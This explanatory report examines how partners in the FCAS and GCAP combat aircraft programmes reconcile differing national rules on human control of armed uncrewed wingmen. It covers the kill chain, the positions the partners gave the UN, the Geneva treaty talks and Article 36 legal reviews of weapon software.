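# How partners in joint combat aircraft programmes handle different rules on human control of weapons

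## What must partners in a joint combat aircraft programme agree about human control?

In a joint combat aircraft programme, several states share the cost and work of developing one military aircraft, and each then buys and flies its own fleet. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain built the Eurofighter this way. Newer programmes would add uncrewed aircraft, some of them armed, to fly beside the crewed jet, and would give software part of the work of finding, choosing and attacking targets.

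States disagree about how much of that work a machine may do. A state that designs its own aircraft can follow its own view, but partners who share a design have to agree which functions the common aircraft will have and which limits each of them may still set alone. Little is publicly known about how they do this, so any account has to rely on treaties, parliamentary reports and comparison with earlier coalitions, which makes its conclusions weaker.

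### Fighter, wingmen and combat cloud

Air forces loosely call the next combat aircraft "sixth-generation", but each is a system of three parts. The first is a stealthy fighter with a pilot on board. The second is a group of uncrewed wingmen, also called loyal wingmen, remote carriers or collaborative combat aircraft, which fly around the fighter and can carry sensors, jamming equipment or weapons. The third is the combat cloud, a network that connects these aircraft with ships, satellites and ground forces so that they can share sensor data and pass each other tasks.

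The combat cloud makes the combination new. Airbus' *A system of systems with the NGWS at its core* describes platforms that can each serve as a sensor, a weapon carrier or a command post. A pilot could then order an uncrewed wingman to fire a missile based on a third aircraft's radar picture. Airbus expects the pieces to arrive in stages, with shared awareness of the battlefield in the late 2020s, existing fighters such as the Eurofighter teamed with a first generation of uncrewed aircraft in the early 2030s, and the full system by 2040. On that schedule, partners will face the question of who controls the wingmen's weapons years before the new fighter arrives.

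Airbus also promises that remote carriers will have a high degree of autonomy while staying "always under human control". It does not define control there, so the phrase would fit either a pilot who approves every shot or one who watches a screen and can call a shot off.

### Two programmes

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) began in 2017 as a French-German project, and Spain joined in 2019. (Britain uses the same name for its own separate national plans.) It was meant to replace France's Rafale and the Eurofighters of Germany and Spain. The French Senate's *FCAS* describes it as three concentric circles, with the fighter in the middle. The second circle adds the remote carriers and the combat cloud, and the three states were to build these two inner circles together. The outermost circle includes whatever each state already owns, from tankers to satellites, so each country would have its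 own system around a shared core. In *The Restructuring of FCAS* (2026), Emil Archambault of the German Council on Foreign Relations counts seven work packages in that core: the fighter, its engine, remote carriers, combat cloud, sensors, stealth and simulation.

The joint fighter project ended in June 2026, when the French and German leaders gave up on breaking a deadlock over control and specifications (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*).

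Sources disagree about which other parts of FCAS will survive. A German official quoted in Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* called the network the "nervous system" of FCAS and said it would continue. Airbus also says the wider system is going ahead as planned, although the current contracts expire at the end of 2026. Archambault calls talk of continuation illusory. The work packages depended on one another and on the fighter, and any further work will start from new objectives, possibly with new teams.

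Later events fit Archambault's reading better. On 17 July 2026 the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) promised to define a "European collaborative combat standard" that would let fighters, collaborative combat aircraft and remote carriers from different countries work together. Writing a common interface is a much smaller task than completing a common weapon system. The paragraph on the standard covers open architecture and secure data sharing but does not mention who must approve an attack. France plans to start the prototype phase of its own fighter in 2027 and full development in 2029, according to *Successeur du Rafale* (Lausson, 2026), and eight German companies have formed a group called Team Gen 6 to develop another. Partners may now have to agree only on what their separate aircraft exchange, rather than on the internal systems of a shared one.

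The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) is going better. Britain, Italy and Japan launched it in 2022 and want the aircraft in service by 2035. Their governments act through a joint body, the GCAP Agency. The industrial side is a single company, Edgewing, which BAE Systems, Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement own in equal thirds. Edgewing's *The ABC of the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP)* (2026) explains that the company will remain the design authority throughout the aircraft's life. A design authority holds the technical knowledge and is responsible for approving changes, so a partner that wants the aircraft to behave differently in 2045 will have to deal with Edgewing.

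The agency gave Edgewing a £686 million contract on 2 April 2026, which Jennings (2026), in *GCAP international contract to be signed 'by end of month'*, describes as a bridge to the first full contract. The full contract followed on 3 July. It is worth £4.6 billion over 18 months and is meant to complete the concept and assessment phase and continue detailed design, according to Edgewing's *Next stage of trinational fighter jet programme takes off with £4.6bn contract* (2026). Much of the design remains open until that contract ends, around the end of 2027. A partner who wants a particular form of human control built in has a strong reason to ask for it now, because changes to a finished aircraft cost more and need everyone's cooperation.

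The programme's membership is also changing. Canada became its first observer in July (Young, Hepher and Plucinska, 2026, *New British prime minister gains early defense win with Canada fighter jet tie-up*), and Germany is in talks about joining.

GCAP's plans still have a large gap over uncrewed aircraft, which raise the hardest questions about autonomy. The programme currently covers the fighter and its own systems. The fighter will work with uncrewed aircraft, but Edgewing wrote in May 2026 that nobody had yet settled who would be responsible for them. A month later, Jennings described these wingmen as national projects. Edgewing's statement is the safer guide to the formal position, though the two accounts are compatible if the governments lean towards national wingmen but have not decided. If each state builds its own wingmen, each can write its own targeting software, and the partners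 need to agree on human control only for the fighter and the orders it can send. FCAS had instead planned to include remote carriers in the shared core.

### One attack, step by step

Air forces divide an attack into six steps, known as the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The FCAS Forum, a German discussion forum led by Airbus and the research organisation Fraunhofer, applies the chain to FCAS in a set of slides, *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021). The slides list uses for artificial intelligence in and around the chain, including target recognition, threat assessment and mission planning.

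Suppose a fighter and two armed wingmen approach a coast where an enemy has hidden a mobile anti-aircraft missile launcher.

In the find step, a receiver on one wingman picks up a burst of radar. Software already has to do most of this step, because no pilot could sort through every signal in the air. To fix the target, the two wingmen compare bearings, work out a position and turn a camera on it. A person or software must then judge whether the shape under the trees is a launcher or a lorry. When the launcher drives off, the wingmen track it, which includes recognising it again when it comes out from behind a hill.

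The next step, target, covers most of what people usually mean by the decision to attack. It includes deciding whether this launcher is worth a missile, which aircraft should fire and with what, whether there are houses beside the road, and whether the rules of engagement (the orders that govern the use of weapons in this operation) allow the shot. FCAS Forum places the check against those rules in the real-time part of the mission, not in the planning beforehand, so whoever or whatever performs it must do so while the launcher is still in reach. The missile is released in the engage step. The assess step, which checks the result, can start the chain again, because software that registers a miss could send a second missile.

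Software could take over a human decision at any of these steps, but the consequences differ. An error in the find step may waste only the time spent looking. An error in the fix step carries into every later step, since a pilot deciding whether to attack "the launcher" has already accepted the software's identification of it. In the target and engage steps, the software would choose what to destroy and attack it.

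Two terms describe the person's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. For example, the wingman's software proposes the launcher as a target, and the wingman fires a missile only if the pilot looks at the image and accepts. With a human on the loop, the machine may attack unless a supervising person stops it. In that case, the pilot's screen might show that the wingman will fire in twenty seconds, with a button to cancel.

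When the pilot can respond and the link works, in-the-loop and on-the-loop control can produce the same strike. They differ when the pilot does nothing, because the pilot is busy or hit, or because jamming has cut the link. An in-the-loop system then doesn't attack, while an on-the-loop system launches the missile unless the designers have added a rule that a lost link cancels the shot. That rule may matter more to a cautious government than whether the system is labelled in-the-loop or on-the-loop.

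Neither term covers how much the person knows. A pilot who has four seconds to decide, with only a blurred image and the label "launcher", is in the loop by definition, even if the software did all the analysis. For this reason, several European states prefer a broader standard, meaningful human control, which requires people to keep real control over the use of force. The exact content of that standard is disputed.

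### Four places where a national rule can bind

After a government decides how much a machine may do, it must put the rule in at least one of four places, each controlled by different people.

The design requirement lists what the aircraft must be able to do. For FCAS, a French and a German general signed a common requirement on 26 April 2018, and Spain approved it the following year. The French Senate reports that it accommodated France's wish to land on an aircraft carrier and Germany's NATO missions, and that it stressed survival in defended airspace and the ability to work with allies. The Senate's summary mentions no rule on human approval, but a design requirement could include one. For example, partners could require that no wingman be physically able to release a weapon without a signal from a person. Such a rule is hard to evade, and it binds every partner, including any that would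 have preferred not to have it.

The legal review comes next. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each state party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Because each state must make this determination separately, two states can examine the same aircraft and reach different conclusions.

An autonomy setting is a switch or parameter in the software that enables, limits or disables an autonomous function for one nation's fleet or for one mission. It lets partners with different policies on human control use the same aircraft. Anyone who can change the setting can change the rule it applies, so its reliability depends on who controls the software.

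Rules of engagement apply to a single operation. Commanders and ministers write them for a particular enemy and place, and may tighten or loosen them within days.

Partners can agree in one of these places and still differ in the others. Suppose partners A and B both sign a requirement that the wingman be able to attack a missile launcher by itself once jamming has cut its link to the pilot. A's lawyers then clear the function for use over the sea and over empty country. B's lawyers clear the aircraft only on condition that a person approves each attack, and B's air force switches the function off across its fleet. Some years later, the two fly together against the launcher on the coast. Refugees are on the coast road, so A's government orders that a person approve every strike.

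That night both air forces fly with a human in the loop, but for different reasons that an observer would not see. A is following an order it can withdraw next week, while B is bound by a legal finding that stands until its lawyers review the weapon again. If the road empties and A relaxes its orders, the signed requirement allows A's wingmen to fire without approval while B's, in the same formation, still need it.

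For the arrangement to work, the partners in this example had to agree on one thing beyond the list of functions. The common design had to include a switch that B could turn off, and B had to be sure that it would stay off. B needed the switch to fly the aircraft lawfully, and A could never have used the function it paid for if the engineers had made human approval a fixed part of the aircraft.

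## How far do the partners' rules on autonomous weapons differ?

Partner B in that example required a person to approve each attack. None of the six real partners gave such a simple rule when the UN Secretary-General asked governments in 2024 for their views on lethal autonomous weapons systems. These are, roughly, weapons that can find, choose and attack targets without further human help, though governments disagree about which weapons count.

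The partners are easiest to compare through their replies, because every government was answering the same request. The United Nations printed the replies of France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Japan in one report, and Britain's is titled *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. These are diplomatic papers, so they show what a government is willing to defend in public, and its air force may set tighter or looser requirements for engineers.

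The six governments agree on a good deal. All hold that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain answerable for what a machine does. Five reject outright any weapon that operates wholly outside human control. Spain, whose reply is only a few short paragraphs long, does so indirectly by supporting a "two-tiered approach" that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. France, Germany and Italy want the same two tiers, with the ban covering weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law.

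The United States belongs to neither programme, but it supplies technology to both and would probably lead many of the coalitions in which the aircraft fly. Its policy, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, was last updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The 2023 wording may change, because the Pentagon now has a working group on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

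| State | Standard of human control | Law or policy | What the red line covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | "Framework of human control"; humans decide over life and death | Policy, built on the claim that weapons beyond the red line already break international law | Development, fielding and deployment |
| France | "Sufficient human control"; commanders keep the critical decisions on lethal force | Policy; wants a new protocol to an existing UN weapons convention | Weapons that nobody can develop and use lawfully |
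| Spain | "Clear human oversight" | Policy: a defence ministry AI strategy of July 2023 | Oversight rule covers development and use; no red line of its own for weapons |
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement", leading to meaningful human control | Policy; regards existing law as enough | Development and deployment |
| Italy | "Appropriate level of human judgment and control" | Policy; wants a new protocol | Weapons that nobody can develop and use lawfully |
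| Japan | Human involvement with "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Policy; wants effective rules, but not legally binding ones | Research, development and operation of unlawful weapons; development of lethal weapons with no human involvement |
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Pentagon policy | No ban; senior approval before development and fielding |

Of the six replies, only Britain's contains the phrase "meaningful human control", although the European Union also uses it. Britain defines it circularly, as enough control to satisfy its own policies, its own ethical principles and the law of war. Britain can therefore change much of what the standard requires by changing its policies.

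The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), an article by Gerald Mako of Cambridge University, presents Germany as a leading advocate of regulation, France as slightly more permissive, and Britain as closest to the United States. This is right about who wants new law, but it is a weaker guide to what each government would let an uncrewed wingman do, because Germany defines the weapon it wants to ban very narrowly. Under the German definition, a lethal autonomous weapons system acts outside human control, permits no further human intervention, and can set its own objectives or change its mission without anyone's approval. An air force would probably not want such a wingman, and most of the functions engineers might plan for a real one would probably fall into the category that Germany wants to regulate rather than ban. The narrow definition suits a government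 that also wants the technology. In a later statement on military AI, Germany (2025) called it indispensable that states can exploit the opportunities.

Japan starts from a much wider category, which includes every lethal weapon that can find, choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on. It rejects only those with no human involvement at all. A German and a Japanese official could therefore both say that their governments oppose lethal autonomous weapons but be referring to quite different systems.

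None of the six replies cites a national statute that sets the standard of control. The law of war binds all six countries, and it already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether a person or a machine aims them. Their other rules are mostly policy. Britain has "no intention" of developing fully autonomous weapons and Japan says much the same, but a new government could change either policy. Germany's position would be harder to reverse if its legal argument is correct, because no minister could then authorise a weapon that crosses the red line.

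Ministries have also turned these positions into instructions for their own staff. JSP 936, a British directive from 2024, sets out how people who build, buy or run military AI must apply the defence ministry's ethical principles. Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 under which officials sort projects for AI-equipped hardware by risk and check the riskier ones for legal and technical problems. German military guidelines and export policy reject fully autonomous lethal systems, according to the Lieber Institute. A ministry can usually amend such instructions without going to parliament, which makes them easier to update but also to loosen.

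### Developing a weapon and using it

Whether a country objects to developing a function or only to using it may matter little if it buys a finished aircraft, but it matters a great deal in a joint programme, where each partner pays for the development. A government that objects only to use can pay its share and switch the function off, as partner B did. One that objects to development has a problem as soon as engineers start writing the code with its money, even if its own fleet never runs it.

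Japan's red line starts at the earliest stage, research. Germany's covers development, fielding and deployment, and Britain's covers development and deployment by any state. None of the six partners names acquisition as a separate act in its red line, although each would acquire its fleet from a joint company. Finland does so in its reply to the United Nations. The omission is probably loose drafting, since no air force can deploy an aircraft it hasn't acquired, and Britain adds that it possesses no fully autonomous weapons.

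These bans on development may never block a joint programme, because every government's red line rules out only extreme forms of autonomy. A wingman that can attack only one kind of target, within a set area and for half an hour, does not clearly cross any of these lines. But a small software change could remove the area or time limit. A partner with a red line on development therefore has reason to ask what the shared code could do without those limits, as well as how its own air force plans to use it.

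In September 2026, the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons told delegates that the group's working definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, according to a UN transcript. The system's intended purpose and main function are irrelevant. On that reading, a wingman with its autonomous attack function switched off might still count as an autonomous weapon, because changing a setting would restore the function. A government could answer that a function it has locked out of its fleet is not a capability of that fleet, and the chair's explanation doesn't settle the matter. Meeting the definition would not make the aircraft illegal, but the aircraft would be subject to whatever rules follow.

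### Three attacks

The differences are easier to see in particular cases, such as the earlier example of the fighter and its armed wingmen off the coast, looking for a missile launcher.

**The pilot approves the target.** All six standards allow the wingman to find the launcher and the pilot to approve the shot. Italy's is the clearest, because it does not count a system as fully autonomous if a human operator keeps "at least the final crucial function", which is deciding whether to use force against a target the machine has already identified and selected.

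The rules are less clear about how much the pilot has to know. France requires the most, saying that people must make informed decisions, with enough information about the likely target, the weapon and the situation to ensure lawful use. Japan's comparable passage requires sufficient information about the weapon system and does not mention the target. A pilot who decides in four seconds, from a blurred image and the label "launcher", has exercised Italy's final function but has probably not made the informed decision that France requires. Italy also wants people to understand how the system works, which training before the flight could provide. No government gives a minimum time or image quality. Britain would oppose a fixed minimum on principle, because it wants the kind of human involvement to vary with the context.

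Suppose a pilot authorises an uncrewed wingman to attack any launcher of a given type along twenty kilometres of coast for the next thirty minutes. Jamming then cuts the link between them, and ten minutes later the wingman finds a launcher that no person has seen.

France comes closest to permitting the shot. It would regulate, rather than ban, systems that commanders task with identifying, selecting and engaging targets "within a specific framework of action", with limits on time, space and objectives. The pilot has set such limits. France also lists the ability to monitor the system's reliability during deployment, which the jamming has removed, but it requires the listed items only to the extent that the law of war does. A French lawyer could probably defend the attack if tests had shown that the wingman behaves predictably when alone.

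Germany's reply can be read as either allowing or forbidding a wingman to attack after its link has failed. The wingman is not a forbidden weapon in Germany's sense, because it has not set its own objectives, and Germany's framework of control includes limits on duration, area and type of target. But Germany adds that humans "have to be continuously able to exercise control" over the weapon. Taken literally, that rules out an attack after the link has failed. Germany also mentions self-deactivation as a safeguard, which is consistent with a wingman that holds its fire when it loses contact. The stricter reading seems likelier, though Germany accepts that designers can build some of the control into the system beforehand.

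Italy's position here is stricter than its joint programme with Britain and Japan might suggest. No person has made the final decision on this particular launcher, and Italy wants an operator to be able to intervene during the high-level functions, which is impossible without a link. Even so, Italy's position does not amount to a prohibition. In its reply, Italy calls a human final decision "sufficient" to keep a system out of the banned category, which leaves open whether another form of control could also be enough. Italy also accepts limits on targets, time and area as ways to bring a system within the law.

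Britain and Japan leave more room for an aircraft to use weapons after its link to the pilot fails. Japan's red line covers lethal weapons that operate "completely without human involvement", and may not apply here because the pilot was involved in setting the class of target, the area and the time. Britain lets the type and timing of human involvement depend on factors including the threat, the environment and the time available. Neither country says what should happen when a link fails. Spain's phrase "clear human oversight" would need interpreting, but it would be awkward to claim oversight of an aircraft that nobody can reach.

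The UN chair made a distinction that would help engineers with this case. A weapon falls within the definition if the people planning the attack have approved only a category of target and the system decides which objects belong to it, but not if they have picked out a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation. Partners could therefore build a wingman that, after losing its link, finishes attacks on launchers a person has already picked out but starts no new ones. That rule would probably satisfy five of the six governments, though Germany might still object because nobody could call off the attack.

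When an air defence missile is seconds away from the fighter, the wingman fires an interceptor without anyone's approval and shoots the missile down.

Only Germany deals with this kind of case directly. It told the United Nations that some self-defence systems, such as the Patriot air defence system, "can and must be able to" work without human intervention once a person has activated them. Germany calls these systems automatic rather than autonomous because, it says, their algorithms are deterministic, while those of autonomous systems work with probabilities.

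That reason does not fit a modern wingman well. Software that recognises a missile by machine learning normally assigns it a probability, which would make the wingman autonomous in Germany's terms even though it does the same job as a Patriot battery. The distinction between deterministic and probabilistic software is also unclear, because a trained neural network can be deterministic in the ordinary sense, giving the same output every time for the same input, and conventional radar software also estimates probabilities when it follows a target. German officials might prefer their other reason, that there is no time for a person to act. The exception would also require somebody to have switched on the self-defence mode beforehand, so "unprompted" can mean only that nobody approved the particular shot.

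Japan's red line covers lethal force, so it might not apply to a weapon that could engage only missiles, which carry no people. Italy takes a broader view, in which lethality depends partly on the context of use and on unintended effects. This would include debris falling on a town, or the software mistaking a crewed aircraft for a missile. France, Spain and Britain mention no exception for self-defence. However, France's category of regulated, partially autonomous systems could cover a shot at a missile. Britain's standard of context-appropriate human involvement could too, since Britain lists time and the nature of the threat among the factors to consider.

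The UN definition contains no general exemption for defence, because the chair excluded purpose as a test. Before the group finished its work, the delegate of Turkey, which belongs to neither programme, put on record that one paragraph of the text does not preclude autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". This is only Turkey's position, but it suggests that at least one government thought the text needed clarifying.

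### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 39 member states at the CCW expert group on autonomous weapons. Its *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) called the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument and said the 39 states were ready to move ahead. They included all three FCAS states (France, Germany and Spain) but only one GCAP state, Italy. The other two GCAP states, Britain and Japan, did not join, nor did the United States.

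The two sides disagree mainly about new law, and their views of human control overlap. The 39 states praised the growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that resembles the language of British policy papers. But Britain sees no gap in the law of war, and Japan told the United Nations that it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* lists both countries, along with the United States, among those that opposed a treaty or were undecided.

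By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had become more specific. It described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. It also placed limits on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful systems, as well as using them. A ban on transfer could matter a good deal to partners who pass software to one another. The text was provisional, and the group treated no part of it as agreed until the whole text was agreed.

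Commenting on the next summer's draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the definition workable and principled and urged states not to weaken it. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Consensus means that none of the six partners blocked the report, but they may not all interpret it in the same way. The report also left open what kind of instrument its contents might become.

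The convention's review conference in November had to decide that. On 22 October a group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict mandate to negotiate. According to Bot Mutiny, they wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Britain again did not join them.

On 21 November, after a week of UN talks that ran into Saturday morning, states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says they made no commitment to binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol became a proposal for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". In the last hours Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to a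 mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were removed. Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia. He writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press describes substantially the same result.

### Would a treaty narrow the differences?

A treaty could give the partners a shared definition of autonomous weapons in place of Germany's narrow one and Japan's broad one, so that German and Japanese officials would at least be discussing the same machines. Binding rules would also outlast a change of minister, and partners could plan around them for the decades a combat aircraft stays in service.

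A binding text would probably come too late to shape the first design. GCAP's current design contract runs out around the end of 2027, while the new mandate runs to 2028 and may end without such a text. Partners who want a rule about lost links, or a switch on the self-defence mode, will have to agree on it themselves.

A text that needs everyone's consent is also unlikely to settle the two harder cases. Governments can all agree to context-appropriate control because each expects to judge the context for itself. Turkey accepted the September report on the understanding that the report's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard. A treaty that used the same language on the same understanding would leave the wingman with the broken link about as unregulated as it is now. The chair's distinction between a chosen group of targets and a mere category would do more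 to settle these cases, provided it were kept in the binding text.

A treaty might even widen the gap between partners in a programme. States choose which of the convention's protocols to accept, and the four partners that joined the 2025 statement are the most likely to accept a strict one. Italy, and Germany if it joins GCAP, could then have a treaty obligation on autonomy, while Britain and Japan, building the same aircraft, would have only their own policies, which they could change.

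## Who decides whether a jointly built weapon is lawful?

Unless states agree on a treaty, each partner in a joint programme must have its own government lawyers judge an armed wingman under existing law. This duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. All six partner states are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its own weapons since 1974 as a matter of policy.

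Article 36 requires a state to review any new weapon, other military equipment or way of fighting that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must check it against the protocol and every other rule of international law that binds that state. There is no exception for weapons that several states design together, so if three states build one aircraft, each must carry out its own review.

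Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that a state is already studying a weapon when it pays a company or university to research one, so its duty to review the weapon's lawfulness has begun. The review at that stage can be light. On that reading, Britain, Italy and Japan must already do at least a preliminary review of any weapon functions that Edgewing is designing for GCAP.

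A reviewer first checks whether a treaty or customary rule bans this kind of weapon outright, as with poison or blinding lasers. If not, the reviewer asks whether its normal use would break the general rules against unnecessary suffering, weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target, and attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. The reviewer only has to consider normal or expected use, because people can misuse almost any weapon.

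The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006) also asks whether a weapon that no rule covers offends the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Buchan thinks these principles only help lawyers to interpret other rules. The disagreement matters little for most weapons, but it matters for autonomous ones because the objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill is largely one of conscience. A partner that follows the ICRC guide could reject an autonomous function that a partner following Buchan would approve.

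### How the partners review weapons

Most parties to the protocol do not seem to run their own reviews. The ICRC (2016) estimated that between 15 and 20 of the 174 did, and said many others relied on information from manufacturers and on other states' reviews.

Britain and Germany are among the minority. British military lawyers review a weapon when the defence ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the finished equipment enters service. Two lawyers sign each review, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016). Since 2015, Germany has had a permanent steering group in which the defence ministry's lawyers work with the ministry's equipment, planning and operations staff. The group's legal finding binds the ministry unless someone overrules it.

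The German details come from the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (2017), for which Boulanin and Verbruggen asked governments to describe their own procedures. It covers nine countries, but not France, Spain, Italy or Japan. By 2006, France had told the ICRC that it carried out reviews under ministry instructions, but it had not made the instructions available. Japan's 2025 guidelines on AI-equipped hardware include a legal check for riskier projects, which may or may not amount to an Article 36 review. A partner can ask the others how their reviews work, since Lawand and colleagues read the protocol as requiring parties to share their procedures, but it has no right to see their findings.

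The known procedures differ in ways that could change the result of a review. Germany wants a sufficiently broad range of realistic missions in which its forces could use the weapon lawfully, so a function that is lawful only over open sea might fail a German review but pass another country's. Britain tries to account for likely changes in the law. In the regulations that Boulanin and Verbruggen describe, the US Navy and Air Force exclude aircraft from their definition of a weapon because an aircraft only carries and launches one, but British lawyers review data links and the software that processes target data. An American review of a wingman's missile could therefore leave out the aircraft itself, which is the part of most concern to a partner.

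### A review of the wingman, step by step

Suppose the wingman from the earlier example carries a missile that every partner approved years ago for its crewed fighters. The software is new. It searches a stretch of coast, identifies a mobile missile launcher and proposes it to the pilot as a target. If jamming cuts the link to the pilot, the software can order the attack itself.

The lawyers have to decide what has changed since the missile's earlier review. Its blast and fragments are the same, so the earlier findings about them can probably stand. Davit Khachatryan makes the same distinction in *Diverging Standards in the Legal Review of LAWS* (2025), a Lieber Institute article about the American wingman aircraft Fury. The missile Fury might carry has already passed a review, but the autonomy software could change how and when the aircraft fires it.

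A government probably can't avoid this review by promising that a pilot will approve every shot and that the software will only give advice. Buchan counts software as a means of warfare if it informs the choice of targets, even when people make the final decision. Software that only helps the aircraft navigate would not need review.

The air force then has to describe how it expects to use the function, because the lawyers cannot judge the software on its own. It has to specify whether the wingman will hunt launchers over open sea, along a country road or at the edge of a port, and who sets the area and the time limit. If the description omits the case in which the link fails, the lawyers will probably not review that case.

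Once the lawyers know how the weapon will be used, they check whether it is specifically banned. No treaty currently bans a wingman of this kind, so they apply the general rules, above all that the air force must be able to direct the weapon at a specific military target. If a pilot picks out the launcher, this depends mainly on the missile's guidance. If software does, the lawyers also need evidence about the software, because a perfectly guided missile can still hit the wrong vehicle.

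They need test results from conditions like those in the description, with error rates for each setting, because a single accuracy figure can mislead badly. In an invented example, the software recognises 95 of every 100 launchers and mistakes one in every 100 lorries for a launcher. On a quiet road with one launcher and ten lorries, about nine in ten of the objects it labels "launcher" are launchers. On a busy road with one launcher and 500 lorries, it will mislabel about five lorries, so roughly five of every six objects it labels "launcher" are lorries. A lawyer could reasonably clear the software for the first road and refuse it for the second, even though its error rates are the same on both.

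The lawyers also need to know where the training data came from. If most of the launcher pictures were taken in deserts and most of the lorry pictures in European towns, the software may have learned to recognise sand rather than launchers. Buchan lists incomplete, synthetic and biased data among the reasons a system may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. An enemy can also exploit such weaknesses, for example by changing a school bus's appearance so that the software takes it for a military vehicle.

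The lawyers also have to know how a pilot cancels an attack, how long the command takes to arrive, and what the wingman does if it never arrives. A German lawyer might give these details more weight than a British one, since Germany told the United Nations that people must be continuously able to exercise control.

Even good evidence may leave doubt, because engineers often cannot explain why a neural network, the kind of software behind most image recognition, gives a particular answer. Buchan warns that a good test record without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement".

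Lawyers are therefore likely to approve the weapon with conditions. They might allow autonomous attacks over the sea and on empty roads, for one type of launcher and for half an hour, and require a pilot's approval everywhere else. Such conditions are normal, and the Netherlands told Boulanin and Verbruggen that it had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without any. The air force can write the conditions into its rules of engagement or operating procedures, or the lawyers can demand a change to the weapon before they approve it.

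### When two partners reach different results

Partners can reach different verdicts without either making a mistake, because they may plan different missions, have seen different tests or have accepted different treaties. The UK Ministry of Defence says it reviews weapons that another state already has in service because states have different obligations and may interpret shared ones differently.

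Most disagreements will probably be about the conditions for using a weapon, and partners can accommodate those. If Germany required human approval near towns and Spain did not, Germany could put the requirement in its own operating procedures or enforce it with an autonomy setting. The two air forces would have to allow for the difference when they flew together.

A finding that a function is unlawful in all circumstances would be much harder to accommodate. Lawand and colleagues say that a state that reaches this finding should stop developing or acquiring the weapon. It could ask for a redesign, have the function removed from its own version or leave the programme, but each option costs more as the design becomes more settled. The other partners could carry on, because one state's finding does not bind another. But Khachatryan argues that a state can be responsible for transferring weapons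 that others are likely to use unlawfully, since the Geneva Conventions oblige it to "ensure respect" for the law of war. On that view, a partner that had helped to write the function would have reason to worry about its use in other fleets too.

Such a complete rejection is unlikely for the functions that air forces seem to want. Germany told Boulanin and Verbruggen that legal grounds alone decide only a few reviews, such as those of weapons that are banned outright. Most reviews supply criteria for a decision in which ministers also weigh politics, money and military need.

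GCAP's founding treaty provides no procedure for reconciling the partners' legal reviews. Under the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (2024), the GCAP Agency coordinates work on airworthiness (showing that the aircraft is safe to fly) "in support of national regulations and requirements". The treaty does not mention reviews under the law of war, though it requires the agency to comply with each partner's regulations. The partners may have agreed a procedure in one of the further arrangements the treaty calls for. If not, the three governments will review the same aircraft with no formal occasion to compare their findings.

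### Software updates

Engineers will change the wingman's software many times after it enters service. Lawyers agree that some of these changes require reopening the legal review, but they disagree about how many.

The UK Ministry of Defence promises a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. Germany reviews weapons after significant modification. Buchan would also reopen a review only after a material change. Buchan rejects continuous review throughout a system's life, which Australia has adopted for autonomous weapons. In Buchan's example, making a drone lighter to save fuel needs no new review, but software used to defend a network needs one if engineers modify it to attack enemy networks.

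The wingman would raise cases between these two. If an update lets it attack radar vans as well as launchers, every partner would probably reopen its review. An update that only compresses the images it sends home should concern nobody. A harder case is one where engineers retrain the recognition software on new pictures, and it finds more launchers than before but also mistakes more fire engines for them. The evidence behind the old verdict would no longer apply to the software in the aircraft, even though the list of functions is the same and an engineer might call the update routine. Lawand and colleagues call for a new review whenever new evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects, and that seems the right rule here. Rather than start again, the lawyers could repeat the old tests on the new version and look closely only where the results had changed.

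Software that keeps learning in service is a bigger problem, since its behaviour could change from what the lawyers approved without anyone issuing an update. Partners could avoid this by letting the aircraft collect data in flight but not retrain its own software.

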